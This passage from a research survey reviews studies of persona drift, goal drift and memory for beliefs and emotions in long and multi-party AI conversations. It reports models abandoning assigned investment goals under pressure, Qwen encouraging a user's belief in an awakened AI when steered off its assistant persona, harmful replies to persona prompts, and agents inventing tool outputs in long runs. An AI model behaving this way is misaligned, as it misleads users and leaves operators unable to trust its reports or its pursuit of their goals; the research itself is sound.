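In those conversations the models fell back on their default role, the helpful assistant that developers train them to be. That role can slip too. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the internal activity of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

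1. They asked each model to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. Five versions of the instruction and 240 questions gave 1,200 answers per role.
2. A judge model picked out the answers in which the model had really taken on the role.
3. The researchers averaged the model's activity over those answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for answers given as the ordinary assistant.
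4. They subtracted one average from the other:

axis = average activity as the assistant − average activity across the other roles.

Researchers find emotion vectors by a similar subtraction. A reply's position on the axis shows how assistant-like the model's activity is while it writes. Moving the model along the axis also changes its behaviour. When Lu and colleagues pushed Qwen away from the assistant end and told it that it was an economist, it answered that it came from São Paulo. Without the push, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. There may be other such directions. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar axis only for measurement.

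To see how the position changes, Lu and colleagues had stronger models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with code or writing. They moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, whichever model played the user.

The user's latest message explains much of this. The researchers could predict 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis from that message's content alone, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the reply had moved from the previous one. Technical questions and requests for a checklist or an edit, which make up almost all of a coding conversation, kept the model at the assistant end. Painful personal disclosures and demands that the model describe its own experience moved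 it away.

So a model may be responding to the current message more than drifting a little further each turn. In one case Lu and colleagues describe, Qwen was told to act as a broker of inside information. After a run of ordinary how-to questions, it returned to the assistant range and then refused the next harmful request about half the time. But users also react to replies. If the model answers a confession like an intimate friend, the user's next message may be more intimate still, and the analysis cannot separate this feedback from the effect of the subject.

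The therapist's role itself is probably not the problem, because models that had not yet had chat training described themselves as therapists and consultants more often when the researchers added the axis. An upset user may instead lead the model to speak as a devoted companion.

### What stabilising the role achieved

Lu and colleagues then set a minimum position on the axis, a method they call *activation capping*. If h is the model's activity at some layer, v the axis scaled to length 1 and τ the minimum, the new activity is

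h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0).

If the minimum is 5 and the current position is 2, the method adds 3v to raise the position to 5. At a position of 7, it changes nothing. The researchers applied this method to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona likely to agree to something harmful. It cut the rate of harmful replies by nearly 60 per cent, while scores on four ability tests held up. The only evidence for long conversations comes from case studies. In one, a user became convinced that they had awakened an AI mind. Qwen encouraged the belief when uncapped and answered more cautiously when capped. The researchers replayed the same user messages both times, so the case study doesn't show how a real person would react to the more cautious replies.

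### Personal questions after hours of coding

All of this comes from simulated users and models well behind the frontier, which makes the real sessions in Ding, Yu and colleagues' *ContextEcho* (2026) a useful check. People donated 57 long sessions with coding agents. The one that the researchers studied most closely had 1,242 turns and 9,643 agent steps. At several points they copied a session and asked an unrelated question, such as which programming language the model likes best. A model that claims no preferences in a fresh chat may answer "Python" after a day of debugging. A judge model scored the answers from 0 (out of role) to 3 (fully the assistant), and

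drift = score after meaningless filler of the same length − score after the real session.

In the main session, 17 of 23 models drifted by at least 0.30 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 drifted by 0.83, while Claude Opus 4.1 hardly drifted at all. In later tests, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 and GPT-6 by near zero.

Across all the sessions, the drift was present by the first checkpoint, about a tenth of the way in, and then declined slightly rather than growing with length. *Compaction*, in which software replaces older context with a summary, changed the drift by only −0.03 on average over 169 occasions. An unrelated session caused about as much drift as the real one. The size of the drift is uncertain, because Claude Sonnet 5's average of 0.165 over the 57 sessions disappeared when the researchers combined the scores of two judges.

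Ding and colleagues asked something personal and looked at that answer, whereas Lu and colleagues, who found that coding keeps models in role, looked at replies about code. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. Naming a favourite language is also a mild lapse. There were practical problems in chats without tools, where some models more often broke an instruction to output one bare command and several wrote far longer replies. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the assistant's usual manner. Repeating the task's own instruction worked equally well, so the reminder's wording about identity probably didn't matter.

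### Models talking to each other

When two models talk to each other, no person brings them back by asking for a checklist. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics with models from six developers. They represented each reply as 384 numbers that reflect its meaning and style. When a model debated a copy of itself, these numbers moved towards values typical of that model, whatever the topic. Ko and Geiping call this end point an *attractor state*. For instance, Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to comment on the conversation itself, while Grok 4.1 stayed combative.

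When different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two thirds of the way from its usual end point to its partner's, while Haiku moved about a quarter. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation.

Ko and Geiping support the claim of separate regions with this ratio:

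separation = average squared distance to the nearest other model's end points / average squared distance of a model's own end points from their centre.

They take any ratio above 1 as a sign that the regions are distinct. But the distance in the numerator already includes the model's own spread, so the ratio cannot fall below 1, and two identical sets of points would score 2. Four of the eight models score below 2. It is more convincing that repeated runs ended in similar places, as did debates in which neither side had a position to defend. Twenty turns are still too few to show that a conversation would stay where it had settled.

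The best-known case, which is more extreme, comes from a 2025 Anthropic report cited by Ko and Geiping. When copies of Claude Opus 4 were left to talk to each other, over 90 per cent of their conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols.

### Keeping a goal through a long run

An agent has a task to hold on to, which makes lapses easier to measure. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage a simulated investment fund with a single goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. News articles and emails then pressed for the other goal without ever ordering a change. *Goal drift* is an agent's departure from the goal it was given at the start. In the version of the score used by Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*,

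drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in the right stocks − money in the wrong stocks) / total budget.

If 70 per cent of the budget is in the right stocks and 30 per cent in the wrong ones, drift is 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3.

In 2025 experiments by Arike and colleagues, all four models drifted from their assigned goals to some extent. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens. Telling a model that its assigned goal was its only goal reduced drift considerably. There were also signs that models increasingly copied the pattern of their earlier actions as the record of those actions grew.

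Menon and colleagues repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which barely drifted over 30 steps under pressure. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini, an older model that had already drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning kept pursuing the wrong goal. Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini with reasoning generally named the right goal but had trouble acting on it. In a related test, several models put new money into the right stocks but never sold the wrong ones. Only GPT-5.1 recovered reliably across the stock-trading tests. An agent that takes over another's work may therefore need more than a correct statement of the goal.

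Models can also stick to a goal for too long. When the researchers changed the goal in the opening instructions halfway through, Qwen3-235B and Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing the old one. Sonnet switched to the new goal when it used reasoning.

These simulations last a few dozen steps. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a much longer test by Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year and is scored on its bank balance, averaged over five runs. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced, finished with over $7,000, while Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000. The shortfall doesn't measure goal drift directly, because poor negotiation and careless choice of suppliers also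 lower the balance, even if the agent pursues profit all year.

The original *Vending-Bench* (2025) shows more clearly how runs break down. Typically the agent misreads its situation, for example by believing that an order has arrived when it hasn't. It then goes off on a tangent and repeats itself, or abandons the business. This happened to both strong and weak models, usually well after their memory had filled up, so a full memory was not the direct trigger. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls it a *meltdown* when an agent's mistakes stop being coherent and it starts to loop, contradict itself and invent tool outputs. In the vending runs, the agent still has the same goal when it first misreads its situation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, also treats a shift in the objective and a growing number of wrong actions as separate failures.

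In Collinear AI's *YC-Bench*, agents run a simulated start-up, and only their notes remain once old messages drop out of the context. How much an agent used its notes was the strongest predictor of its success. Failing to spot hostile clients accounted for 47 per cent of bankruptcies. Claude Opus 4.6 turned $200,000 into an average of $1.27 million, while Sonnet 4.6 went bankrupt in two of its three runs.

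*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) tested three frontier models on three long tasks. For the two models with million-token windows, the point at which the software compacted the context made no measurable difference. The goal of these tasks never changes and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can look up most of what the summary leaves out. But if the summary omits a constraint that was given only in the chat, such as Ilya's pricing rule, which he stated once, the agent has no file to recover it from.

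## Tracking what several people know, believe and want

Ilya's pricing rule has one current value for the whole group, but people may disagree about the same fact and change their minds at different times. Suppose that at message 86 of the friends' chat, Maya writes that the agency hands over keys from 2 p.m. Tomas leaves the chat at message 88, and at message 92 Maya books a train that arrives at 1.30 p.m. At message 96, Ilya corrects her, saying that the agency opens at 4 p.m. Tomas does not see the correction when he rejoins at message 101.

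| When can they collect the keys? | After message 86 | After message 96 | After message 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
| Maya's belief | 2 p.m. | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. |
| Tomas's belief | 2 p.m. | 2 p.m. | 2 p.m. |
| Ilya's belief | Unknown | 4 p.m. | 4 p.m. |

A tracker with one value per fact has only the top row, so it cannot work out that Tomas still needs the correction. A tracker with one value per person can, but by message 101 it has lost Maya's old belief, which explains her early train. To answer both kinds of question, the record needs an entry for each person at each time. A simple rule fills it in:

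belief of person *p* at message *t* = the latest statement on the matter, up to *t*, that *p* has read and accepted.

Applying the rule takes judgement because people skim messages and don't believe everything they read. Some entries also have to stay empty. For example, Ilya may have known the opening time all along or looked it up just before he wrote.

### The belief before the correction

Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026), in *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, tested whether models can recover both a person's old belief and the one that replaced it. Llama 3 70B played both characters in ten-turn dialogues. Each character had private information and, before every message, wrote down a thought that the other could not see. The point at which a character's belief would change was planned in advance, usually between turns 4 and 8.

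In one dialogue, Alex wants a table for an anniversary dinner and assumes that the restaurant takes same-day bookings. At turn 4, Alex learns from Ben, the manager, that it requires 24 hours' notice. The models being tested then answered multiple-choice questions about what Alex believed before the change, what Alex believed after it and when the change happened. The full test, DToM-Track, has 5,794 questions. These are the percentages of correct answers, where guessing would give 25:

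| Question | Average of six models | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When did the belief change? | 67.5 | 76.1 | 75.0 | 47.2 |
| What does the person believe now? | 63.9 | 71.3 | 68.5 | 57.9 |
| What does one person think the other believes? | 47.2 | 62.0 | 57.9 | 37.0 |
| What does one person wrongly assume about the other? | 44.7 | 59.2 | 45.9 | 35.6 |
| What did the person believe before the change? | 27.7 | 40.9 | 27.6 | 12.1 |

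"Belief" is shorthand here, since over half of the questions concern intentions and desires, and others concern emotions and knowledge.

The old belief is only a few messages back, so the models have not exceeded their context windows. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12.1, well below chance, which suggests that it favored a wrong answer over the others. In Alex's case, one of the wrong options is the new belief, and a model that tends to pick the latest value will often choose it. Dokme and Heck's classifiers could still recover an old value at its first mention, so the models may have trouble selecting the right value.

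Nguyen and colleagues compare the models' lower scores on old beliefs than on current ones with recency bias in human memory, and conclude that model size alone does not explain the gap. Their figures suggest that size does play some part. Between Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, the score on old beliefs rose by 28.8 points and the score on current beliefs by 13.4, so the gap narrowed but remained wide. The researchers had models check the questions and did not measure how well people answer them, so some of the errors may come from unclear questions. Cues in the dialogues, such as "Actually" and "Wait", may have helped the models score highly on noticing a change.

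All six models are small or old. According to *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks* (2026), frontier models now often pass short false-belief tests but still do worse than people on tests with longer chains of events and more characters. In its experiments, scores rose substantially when outside software parsed the story and tracked its events. Many apparent failures to understand a belief may therefore be failures to track events. Some current models track events well when they can write out their steps, as Lee's room swaps showed, so they may recover Alex's old belief far more reliably than these six did.

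Models can also make the opposite mistake and assume too readily that a person's belief has changed. *MuSeToM* (2026) tests whether models can judge when something a character senses is enough to change the character's mind. Models tended to infer changes of mind too readily, and they had difficulty telling striking evidence from sufficient evidence. For example, when Tomas posts again at message 101, his return is easy to notice, but it isn't evidence that he knows about the keys.

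### Using a mental state to predict the next message

Knowing what someone believes or wants should help to predict what they will write next. *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested these two abilities separately, using extracts of about five turns and 200 words from real conversations between people in counselling, emotional support and persuasion. In one task, a model read an extract and picked the right description of a speaker's belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge or trust. In the other, it received only a written profile of those six states and had to pick which of four continuations fitted.

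| Model | Naming the state | Picking the continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98–99% | 80–87% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92–97% | 20–38% |
| GPT-5 | 93–95% | 15–17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 97–99% | 10–12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 93–94% | 6–13% |

The ranges cover the three sources of conversation. Most of the 14 models scored 25 per cent or less on the continuations, which is no better than guessing. The task is possible, since a professional counsellor answered all 20 items in a sample correctly. A second expert and Gemini 3 Pro each got 16 right.

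Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models can infer mental states but cannot use them. That can't be the whole explanation, because the scores are below the 25 per cent that a model would get by guessing. GPT-4o had written the wrong options to resemble the right one closely, and something about them evidently led other models to choose them. When the researchers replaced them with continuations from unrelated conversations, scores rose by 44 to 83 points, and GPT-5 reached 95 per cent on the counselling items. So the models could use the profile to rule out unrelated continuations, but not to pick the right one from several similar ones.

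Scores also rose steadily as the researchers restored more of the conversation. They consider using the conversation a shortcut, since the topic alone can reveal the answer. But a chatbot normally has access to the conversation, so the low scores don't show that it would fail to predict the next message in practice. The low scores are more relevant to a memory system that passes on only a profile. If a model receives a profile of Ruth that includes her distrust of Ilya and her wish to be consulted, but doesn't receive her messages, it is in much the same position as in this test.

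Trust was the hardest state for several models to name. GPT-4.1 answered 78 per cent of the trust questions and 97 per cent of the belief questions correctly, while GPT-5 scored 84 and 95 per cent. Five turns contain little evidence of trust, which tends to build or fade over a longer period, as it does between Ruth and Ilya. The models are hard to compare with ordinary people because the crowd workers who tried the naming task scored only 24 to 32 per cent, which Yadav and colleagues attribute to lapses of concentration.

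### Four people, five scenes

In a group conversation, one remark has to suit several people. If the assistant reassures Maya that the flat is settled, Ruth may take it as proof that nobody asked her. Liang and Nakamura (2026), in *Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue*, built a test of this called SocialMindChange. It has 1,200 settings, each with four characters and five linked scenes. For example, one character might try to encourage another without putting off a competitive colleague. The model has to choose what the first character should say next, how the remark will change what each person believes, feels and intends, why it works, and which five-step plan leads to the desired end. All the questions are multiple-choice, so the test doesn't involve models talking to a group.

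Five graduate students who answered a fifth of the questions averaged 76.6 per cent. The nine models averaged 22.4 per cent, 54.2 percentage points lower. The best model, GPT-4o, scored 48.9 per cent, 27.7 points below the students. The models' average is a poor guide to how a good model performs, because it includes Mistral-7B at 9.9 per cent and DeepSeek-V2 at 4.2 per cent. Random guessing would score above 4.2 per cent on any ordinary multiple-choice test, so some models may have failed to answer in the required form. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

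GPT-4o was much better at choosing a remark than at predicting how the remark would affect each listener. It chose the right next move in 62 to 77 per cent of cases, depending on the mental state, compared with 73 to 86 per cent for the students. It scored 33 to 41 per cent on questions about how people's states would change, while the students scored 75 to 79 per cent.

Later scenes also seemed to interfere with how well models tracked earlier ones. In stories that Liang and Nakamura extended to seven scenes, GPT-4o was right about the change from the third scene to the fourth only 21 per cent of the time. When they cut the last three scenes, the figure rose to 35 per cent. This resembles the trouble that models had with Alex's old belief, although the shorter text may also have helped. GPT-4o's accuracy also fell as the number of characters grew, from 48.9 per cent with four to 45.3 with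 five and 37.5 with six.

### What changes when many people speak

In a chat between one user and one assistant, the messages normally alternate, so it is clear who wrote each one and for whom. *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (Sapkota, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reviews the problems that arise when more people join. A model has to decide when to speak and whom to address, and sort overlapping messages into threads. On the sorting task, a system that represented the links between messages as a graph did better than GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

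Groups complicate a record of beliefs and wishes in several ways:

- *Attribution.* If Ruth writes that she is happy with the flat, she is reporting her own view. If Ilya writes that Ruth is happy with it, he is reporting his view of hers, and he may be wrong. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAKERMEM-R1*, call the person who provides a piece of information its source and the person it concerns its owner. In Ilya's message, the source is Ilya and the owner is Ruth.
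- *Addressee.* "You could have asked me" is a complaint about one particular person. If Ruth writes it just after messages from both Ilya and Maya, a model that picks the wrong one will record a quarrel that doesn't exist and miss the one that does.
- *Views that coexist.* Ruth may still want the cabin after Maya has asked for a flat. A note that "the group wants a flat" turns one member's wish into everybody's.
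- *Words that depend on the speaker.* "The early train" may be the 7.10 for Ruth and the 9.40 for Tomas if they live in different cities. Yang and colleagues give the example of "token", which means a piece of text to people who work on language models and a login credential to people who design computer systems.

Search methods do particularly badly when a question requires everyone's view. Some questions in SocialMemBench, a test of memory for group chats, require the position of each member. Zheng and colleagues tested keyword search on these questions, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing the answers, and it got 4.5 per cent right. A search returns the messages that match best, which may all come from the most talkative members, so it can miss people who wrote only one relevant message.

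### Answering for someone who was away

*DIAMONDS* (Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues, 2025) is a test built around participants' absences from a conversation. Its 584 conversations, written with the help of language models, each have four to seven participants who discuss quantities such as costs or staff numbers. A random process determines who leaves, who returns and who changes a figure in the meantime. For each of the 3,786 questions, the model must give either the true total or the total that one participant would calculate.

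In one conversation, a group plans a science fair. Alex needs 15 handouts at $2 each, and Chen needs 6 motors at $20 each. While Chen is away, Alex raises the number of handouts to 20. Chen comes back and asks for 2 more motors. Counting only these two items, the true cost is

20 × 2 + 8 × 20 = $200,

but Chen would calculate

15 × 2 + 8 × 20 = $190.

To get Chen's figure, a model has to use the new number of motors and the old number of handouts. Always taking the latest value gives the wrong answer, and so does going back to the values from before Chen left.

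| Model | True total | One person's total, if they missed nothing relevant | One person's total, if they missed a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.0% | 78.4% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 54.8% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 69.2% | 51.6% | 21.7% |

Claude could do the arithmetic, and its score barely fell when it had to answer for a named person who knew everything relevant. Its score fell by about 50 points when it had to leave out a message that the person had not heard. GPT-4o and Llama did worse even when the person had missed nothing, so they had some difficulty just taking someone else's viewpoint. The models wrote out their reasoning and had five rounds to revise it. Ghosh and colleagues estimate from a sample that about 91 per cent of the items are valid, so faulty questions can explain only a small part of the drop. The test covers only models from 2024, not current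 ones.

Software can make the task easier when it has a record of who was present. Before the model works out what Tomas believes, a program could remove messages 89 to 100 from a copy of the transcript. The model would then read only what Tomas could have read, and the latest value in the copy would usually be the one he believes. The method fails when somebody is present but not paying attention, or hears the news in a private call.

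Tracking who has heard what can help a model decide what to tell whom. In *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), agents with unequal information have to share what is useful in a group without revealing what is private. Adding a belief-tracking step to GPT-4o reduced critical privacy violations from 9.9 to 2.7 per cent of cases and raised its combined score for handling information from 15 to 40 per cent. The assistant in the friends' chat would need the same judgement if Maya had told it privately about money troubles and Ilya then asked why she wanted the cheapest cabin.

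### Thirty thousand messages

The conversations in these tests are short enough for a model to read in full. Those in Yang and colleagues' GroupMemBench are far longer, with 30,000 messages among 6 to 18 participants in each of four workplace settings. GPT-5 wrote the messages. Some contain mistakes, many disagree with an earlier message, and a few reverse a decision. The conversations average 2.7 million tokens, too long for a million-token context window, so the answering model depends on a memory system or a search.

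GPT-4o-mini wrote the memory systems' notes, and GPT-5 answered the questions. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Method | Updated facts | Terms that depend on the speaker | Dates and times | Declining when there is no answer | Average over six types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 17.8 | 37.7 | 54.9 | 77.1 | 46.0 |
| Keyword search (BM25) | 25.2 | 14.2 | 54.9 | 78.0 | 43.2 |
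| HippoRAG | 27.1 | 30.2 | 29.6 | 75.2 | 39.7 |
| Mem0 | 4.7 | 11.3 | 16.7 | 82.6 | 25.7 |

BM25 ranks messages by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. It uses no language model to prepare the messages, yet it beat four of the five memory systems. Some of the alternatives cost up to $51 per setting to build the memory. No method correctly answered more than 27.1 per cent of the questions about updated facts. Mem0 did worst on these because it stored new statements beside the outdated ones without marking which applied.

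These scores do not estimate how often a memory system fails in everyday use, because the test contains only questions that a baseline system with a search tool failed. When the baseline answered a question correctly during construction, the researchers made the question harder. Suppose the baseline answers 90 of 100 ordinary questions, and the test consists of the 10 it misses. Another system that answers the same 90 and 4 of the remaining 10 is right 94 per cent of the time in ordinary use but scores 40 per cent on the test.

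Selecting questions this way is also more likely to keep those with wrong reference answers than sound ones, because even a good baseline will appear to fail a question if its reference answer is wrong. Since the baseline used search, the selection may also put search methods at a disadvantage, which would make BM25's result more impressive.

Most errors occurred because the system had not retrieved the message with the answer, which happened in 41 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the method. In another 7 to 24 per cent, GPT-5 received the right message but still answered wrongly. The exception was terms whose meaning depends on the speaker, where accuracy mostly stayed below 40 per cent even when the model had the right message. For example, a search can find the message in which a manager mentions "alignment", but the model must also work out that an engineer's question about "PPO",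 a training method, concerns the same thing.

### Do speaker labels help?

Zheng and colleagues designed a memory system, SpeakerMem-R1, around the difference between source and owner. It keeps every original message with its speaker, time and channel. A language model also writes notes about individuals and about the group, and each note records its source, its owner and the messages that support it. When something changes, the system adds a new note and links it to the old one, which it keeps. It retrieves the latest note for questions about the present and can retrieve the whole chain for questions about the past. This is close to the record needed to track Maya's change of mind about the keys.

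The researchers ran it on three tests with two different models, each of which wrote the notes, helped with the search and answered the questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | Model | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best other memory or search | Whole chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GroupMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 47.9 | 44.6 (BM25) | Too long |
| GroupMemBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7 | 46.2 (BM25) | Too long |
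| SocialMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64.9 | 56.8 (A-Mem) | 69.4 |
| SocialMemBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.4 | 61.3 (HippoRAG) | 71.3 |
| EverMemBench | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9 | 52.5 (BM25) | Too long |
| EverMemBench | GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.0 | 57.6 (HippoRAG) | Too long |

SpeakerMem-R1 beat the best alternative in five of the six comparisons, but on GroupMemBench the result depends on the model. It scored 3.3 points above the best alternative with DeepSeek and 3.5 points below it with GPT-5.6 Luna. Each difference amounts to about 25 of the 745 questions. Zheng and colleagues report the gain in the summary of their results but the loss only in a table.

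DeepSeek's scores on some types of question changed more than its average did, in both directions. Compared with BM25, accuracy rose from 23.4 to 33.6 per cent on updated facts and from 15.1 to 31.1 per cent on terms that depend on the speaker. Labels and linked notes should matter most for these questions. But the model correctly declined fewer unanswerable questions, down from 89.9 to 73.4 per cent. Tavakoli and colleagues found the same trade-off in two-person conversations.

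SpeakerMem-R1 offers little for a chat that fits in the context window. On SocialMemBench, whose groups average fewer than 175 messages, both models did better with the whole chat than with SpeakerMem-R1. Switching off an optional follow-up search raised DeepSeek's SpeakerMem-R1 score to 69.2, which only matches its score with the whole chat. The friends' 300 messages are closer to SocialMemBench's chat lengths than to GroupMemBench's 30,000 messages.

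It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the labels. Accuracy fell on all three tests when the researchers removed the original messages or the notes, and when they kept only the notes on individuals or only those on the group, but none of these experiments removed only the labels.

SpeakerMem-R1's records also have no field for who read a message, so they, like a plain summary, would not show that Tomas had missed the news about the deposit. Zheng and colleagues list membership changes and implicit audiences among the remaining problems.

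## Following a person's emotions across turns and months

A memory system can store every message in the friends' chat with the right speaker and time without recording how Ruth felt when she wrote hers. Working out a person's emotions involves three separate tasks, and a model may be good at one and poor at another.

| Task | Example | What the model has to read |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the emotion in one message | At message 140, Ruth writes that nobody asked her, as usual. She is probably resentful. | The message and a little context |
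| Following its course through a conversation | Ruth jokes with Ilya early on, is curt by message 60 and mocks him at message 232. | Many messages, in order |
| Understanding it from earlier events | A user feels overwhelmed by a sister's engagement, months after mentioning a break-up. | Something the user disclosed in another session |

### Naming an emotion in a long text

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LongEmotion*, set models six emotional tasks with long inputs or outputs. These are scores from the version of January 2026, without any added search:

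| Task | What the model does | Average tokens | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification (%) | Names the emotion in a short passage hidden in unrelated book text | 30,139 | 50.1 | 56.5 | 73.8 |
| Detection (%) | Finds the one passage whose emotion differs from the others | 4,106 | 19.1 | 24.5 | 22.8 |
| Questions (F1, 0–100) | Answers questions about psychology texts | 11,207 | 50.1 | 45.5 | 43.2 |
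| Summary (out of 5) | Summarises the causes, symptoms and treatment in a counselling report | 15,341 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.42 |
| Conversation (out of 5) | Replies to a client in the last stage of counselling | 4,856 | 3.77 | 3.99 | 4.67 |
| Expression (0–100) | Writes a long account of its feelings in an imagined situation | 8,546 (output) | 81.0 | 81.8 | 86.8 |

Detection has the shortest inputs and by far the lowest percentages, so length is not the main difficulty there. The model has to compare the emotions in several passages, which is closer to following a mood than naming one emotion would be. But the passages are unconnected, so the task doesn't involve following one person's changing feelings. Some of the classification items come from a dataset on sentiment in financial texts, so they don't concern a person's feelings.

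GPT-4o judged the last three tasks, and its scores don't always match what the researchers saw when they read the replies. GPT-5 scored highest on conversation, but Liu and colleagues thought it mostly applied psychological knowledge to give advice and showed little real empathy. In one summary, GPT-5 added a slap that isn't in the report.

Adding a second model improved some results. Qwen3-8B's classification score fell from 48.0 to 41.6 per cent when the model received only passages retrieved by a search, but rose to 62.9 per cent when a second model also commented on the emotions in them. The second model was GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3, so the gain may largely come from a stronger model's reading of the passages.

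### Emotion as a chain of states

*Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (Tan, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tracked how a simulated user's emotions changed during long conversations. GPT-4o played a distressed user in 118 situations, and each of 18 models continued the conversation for 40 more exchanges, each consisting of a message and a reply. In some runs, the user faced one or three new misfortunes, such as a family gathering with more successful peers. A small model scored the sentiment of every exchange from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

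Their framework, ETrajEval, divides this range into a few ordered states and treats the conversation as a *Markov chain*, in which the next state depends only on the present one:

P(next state | all earlier states) = P(next state | present state).

Let m(i, j) be the probability of moving from state i to state j. ETrajEval computes three measures:

- *Baseline Emotional Level* (BEL) is the average state after each exchange.
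- *Emotional Trajectory Volatility* (ETV) is the sum of w(i) × (j − i) × [m(i, j) − m(j, i)] over all pairs in which j is the better state. The weight w(i) makes improvements from low states count for more. Despite the name, a high value means that the user tends to move upwards.
- *Emotional Centroid Position* (ECP) has two coordinates, the average state before a move and the average state after it.

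Suppose there are three states, 1 for negative, 2 for neutral and 3 for positive, with w(1) = 1 and w(2) = 0.5. A user goes through the states 1, 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 3. Counting the six moves gives these probabilities:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The measures are then

BEL = (1 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 3) / 6 = 2.33

ETV = 1 × 1 × (0.5 − 0) + 1 × 2 × (0 − 0) + 0.5 × 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.75

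ECP = (2.00, 2.33).

The second coordinate of the ECP equals the BEL, as it always does when the probabilities are simple counts from the same conversation. The difference between the two coordinates is then the last state minus the first, divided by the number of moves, here (3 − 1) / 6 = 0.33. Tan and colleagues interpret this difference as a sign of how consistent the user's emotion is, but with simple counts it depends only on where the user started and ended.

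These measures can also fail to reflect the order of events. A user who goes through 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 2, 3 makes the same six moves in a different order, so all three stay the same even though the setback comes later.

The Markov assumption leaves out how a person arrived at a state. If Ruth sounds neutral, a Markov chain assigns the same probability to her being angry next, whether the neutral state followed an hour of jokes or a string of insults. But resentment can build up while each message sounds much like the last. A single table of probabilities also hides changes in the pattern, such as a user taking longer to recover from each new setback. And a scale from negative to positive may give grief and rage the same score.

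Defining a state by the last few moods would restore some of the history, but it would need more data. Five moods tracked over three exchanges give 5³ = 125 possible states, too many to estimate from 40 exchanges.

English BEL scores, multiplied by 100, ranged from 33.9 for Mistral-3.2-24B to 49.0 for Kimi-K2-Preview. All but one of the 18 models scored higher in English than in Chinese, and Tan and colleagues conclude that models give better support in English. Part of the gap may be due to the scorer, which agreed with human labels about 90 per cent of the time on English dialogues and 75 per cent on Chinese ones. The labels distinguished only positive from negative.

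ETrajEval also measures how the simulated user fares, which is different from measuring whether the model detects a change in mood. A model that flatters every user might keep the average score high without tracking anyone's mood.

### A feeling that an earlier event explains

*ES-MemEval* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a test of emotional support over many months, includes a user who finds their sister's engagement overwhelming. This reaction makes sense only to a reader who remembers an earlier break-up. A model that represents emotions as a chain of states would treat feeling worse after good news as just an unlikely transition.

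The test has 18 virtual users, who average 22 sessions over 15 months. Each history contains about 500 turns but only 13,300 tokens, so it fits easily in a current model's context window. The first sessions come from real support conversations, though the researchers combined different people's conversations into one user's past. GPT-4o then wrote further sessions from a timeline of events, and annotators checked them.

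The 1,209 questions cover five memory abilities. GPT-4o graded each answer from 0 to 2. The figures compare models that received the history directly with models that received the four sessions that a search ranked highest.

| Ability | What it involves | Mistral-24B, history → search | GPT-4o, history → search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information extraction | Finding facts within and across sessions | 1.03 → 1.42 | 1.22 → 1.46 |
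| Temporal reasoning | Working out the order and causes of events | 0.84 → 1.04 | 1.13 → 1.20 |
| Conflict detection | Resolving contradictions to match the user's current state | 0.96 → 1.32 | 1.00 → 1.46 |
| Abstention | Declining when the history has no answer | 1.20 → 1.43 | 1.67 → 1.30 |
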